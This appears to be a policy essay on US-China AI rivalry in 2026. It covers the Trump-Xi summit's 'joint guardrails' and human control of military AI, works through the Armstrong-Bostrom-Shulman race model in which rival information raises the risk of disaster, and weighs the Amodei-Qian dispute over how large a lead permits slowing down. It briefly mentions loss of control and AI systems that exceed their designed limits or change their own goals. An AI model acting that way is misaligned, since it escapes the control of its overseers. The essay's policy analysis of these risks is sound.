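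The case for speed persisted. In May, *Qiushi* itself had published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute, which repeated Xi's view that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian news site SIA. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. After an opinion article in The New York Times predicted that Beijing would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed it as fiction and pointed readers to AI Plus.

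These statements are compatible, because Gao's position allows China to develop AI as fast as it can while restricting the self-directed systems that the *Qiushi* article warns about. The article is good evidence that the Party lets people discuss loss of control at a high level, but poor evidence that Beijing will slow down. It doesn't show that Beijing has decided to race either, though that inference is less far-fetched than it sounds, because an official who comes to believe in an intelligence explosion would see both a danger and a reason not to let the United States have one first.

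### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met in Shenzhen three days later. They had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Hours before the November talks, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

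The next day Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying that both leaders want humans involved whenever armed forces use AI to make decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", which could leave minor ones to machines.

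China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both governments have now said publicly that AI could be dangerous to them both, but neither has promised to train smaller models, admit inspectors or slow development.

### Why beliefs about a rival matter

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how such beliefs can change the danger even when nobody's technology changes. Each team in their model has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 and 1. Care takes time, so the team with the higher value of

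c − s

finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. With e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and a team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 0.8.

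If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by setting its safety effort to half that capability. The leader chooses 0.6, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 36 percent chance of winning safely. Cutting its effort to 0.4 would raise its chance of winning to 80 percent but lower its chance of winning safely to 32 percent. It therefore stays at 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

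If both teams learn both capabilities and the leader stays at 0.6, the follower can win by cutting its own safety effort to just under 0.2. The follower's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but the follower considers defeat equally bad, so it would take the risk. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.4, where even a follower that takes no care can't beat it. This raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

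When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety effort equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader's capability is 1.2 in every row below.

| What the leader knows | Enmity | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The rival has 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The rival has 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The rival has 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

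Learning that a rival is close raises the danger, and learning that it is far behind lowers it. In this example, this knowledge raises the average danger over all possible pairs of capabilities from 33 to 42 percent, because a team with a huge lead can't take more than full care. The average falls with some other settings. If neither team knew even its own capability, both would take full care in this example and the danger would be zero. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that more information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

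False information can do the same. If the rival has 0.4 but the leader believes it has 0.8, the leader cuts its safety effort to 0.4 and takes a 60 percent risk when a 20 percent risk would have been enough to win. An exaggerated report of Chinese strength would have this effect on an American company that believed it. The summit might lower the risk by reducing enmity. In the last row, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent without changing either side's capability, but nobody knows whether "joint guardrails" will reduce enmity.

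Several of the model's assumptions fit the US and China poorly. It assumes both teams are competing for the same prize, which is doubtful for China. It treats each country as one team, but the leading American companies are closer in capability to each other than to any Chinese developer, so Anthropic may well be the rival that makes OpenAI cut corners. It also holds capabilities fixed, although in practice followers learn from the leader.

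The least realistic assumption is probably that the race ends when the first team finishes. If the follower builds its own AI a few months later, with less care, it could still cause the disaster the leader avoided. A careful leader is then safe only if it can stop the follower, help it be careful, or defend everyone against its mistakes.

### How large a lead is enough

The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety. Dario Amodei applies the same logic in his rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

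Qian, writing in December 2026, objects that nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough. She also thinks benchmarks have little to do with how threatened Americans feel. The benchmarks keep showing China months behind, and people respond that China must be winning at something else. She examines several of these arguments and finds most of them weak.

- **Talent.** A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
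- **Data.** China's surveillance system and closed platforms are supposed to give it a private store of training data. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, companies rarely share what they collect, and laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. More of the recent gains come from specialised data for later stages of training, where she thinks the Chinese industry is at an early stage.
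- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it.

She argues that people who cite these advantages mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities, and treat single examples as representative. Each new worry increases the lead that Washington wants before it will slow down.

Amodei's best answer is that his rule doesn't need a threshold, because it sets an upper limit on slowing down and any lead allows some slowing. If American models are about seven months ahead, American companies could spend several of those months on safety now and keep the rest as a margin for error. That margin should be generous, because outsiders can't see either side's unreleased models and a theft could wipe out the lead overnight. On this reading, Qian has found a fault only in how Washington uses the argument.

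Amodei's limit may be too strict. It is exact only for a follower that discovers everything itself at the leader's old pace. In the earlier copying example, which uses invented numbers, the follower is six months behind and copies half of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need about eight months to catch up. If the leader ran at half speed, the follower would get closer but never overtake it. Anthropic says that copying explains much of China's progress. The more China relies on copying, the more American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

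Qian's best answer is that a limit without a starting point leaves the decision to whoever is most worried. If a seven-month lead is already enough to allow a slowdown, people who want a larger lead first should have to explain what the extra months are for. Her case is strongest for a slowdown lasting months, because the advantages she sets aside would start to matter over several years.

A larger US lead could also provoke China, a risk that neither side of this dispute treats as central. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed state might risk war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Past some point, extra months of lead might give the United States less time for safety work and give China a stronger motive to interrupt it.

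A government could estimate how long a lead it needs by starting with how long the work it hopes to do during that lead would take. If testing and securing a model that can run its own research took four months, a five-month lead would be just enough, and a 24-month lead would add only a safety margin. If the work took three years, no forecast lead would be long enough, and the government could get the time only through an agreement under which China slowed down too.
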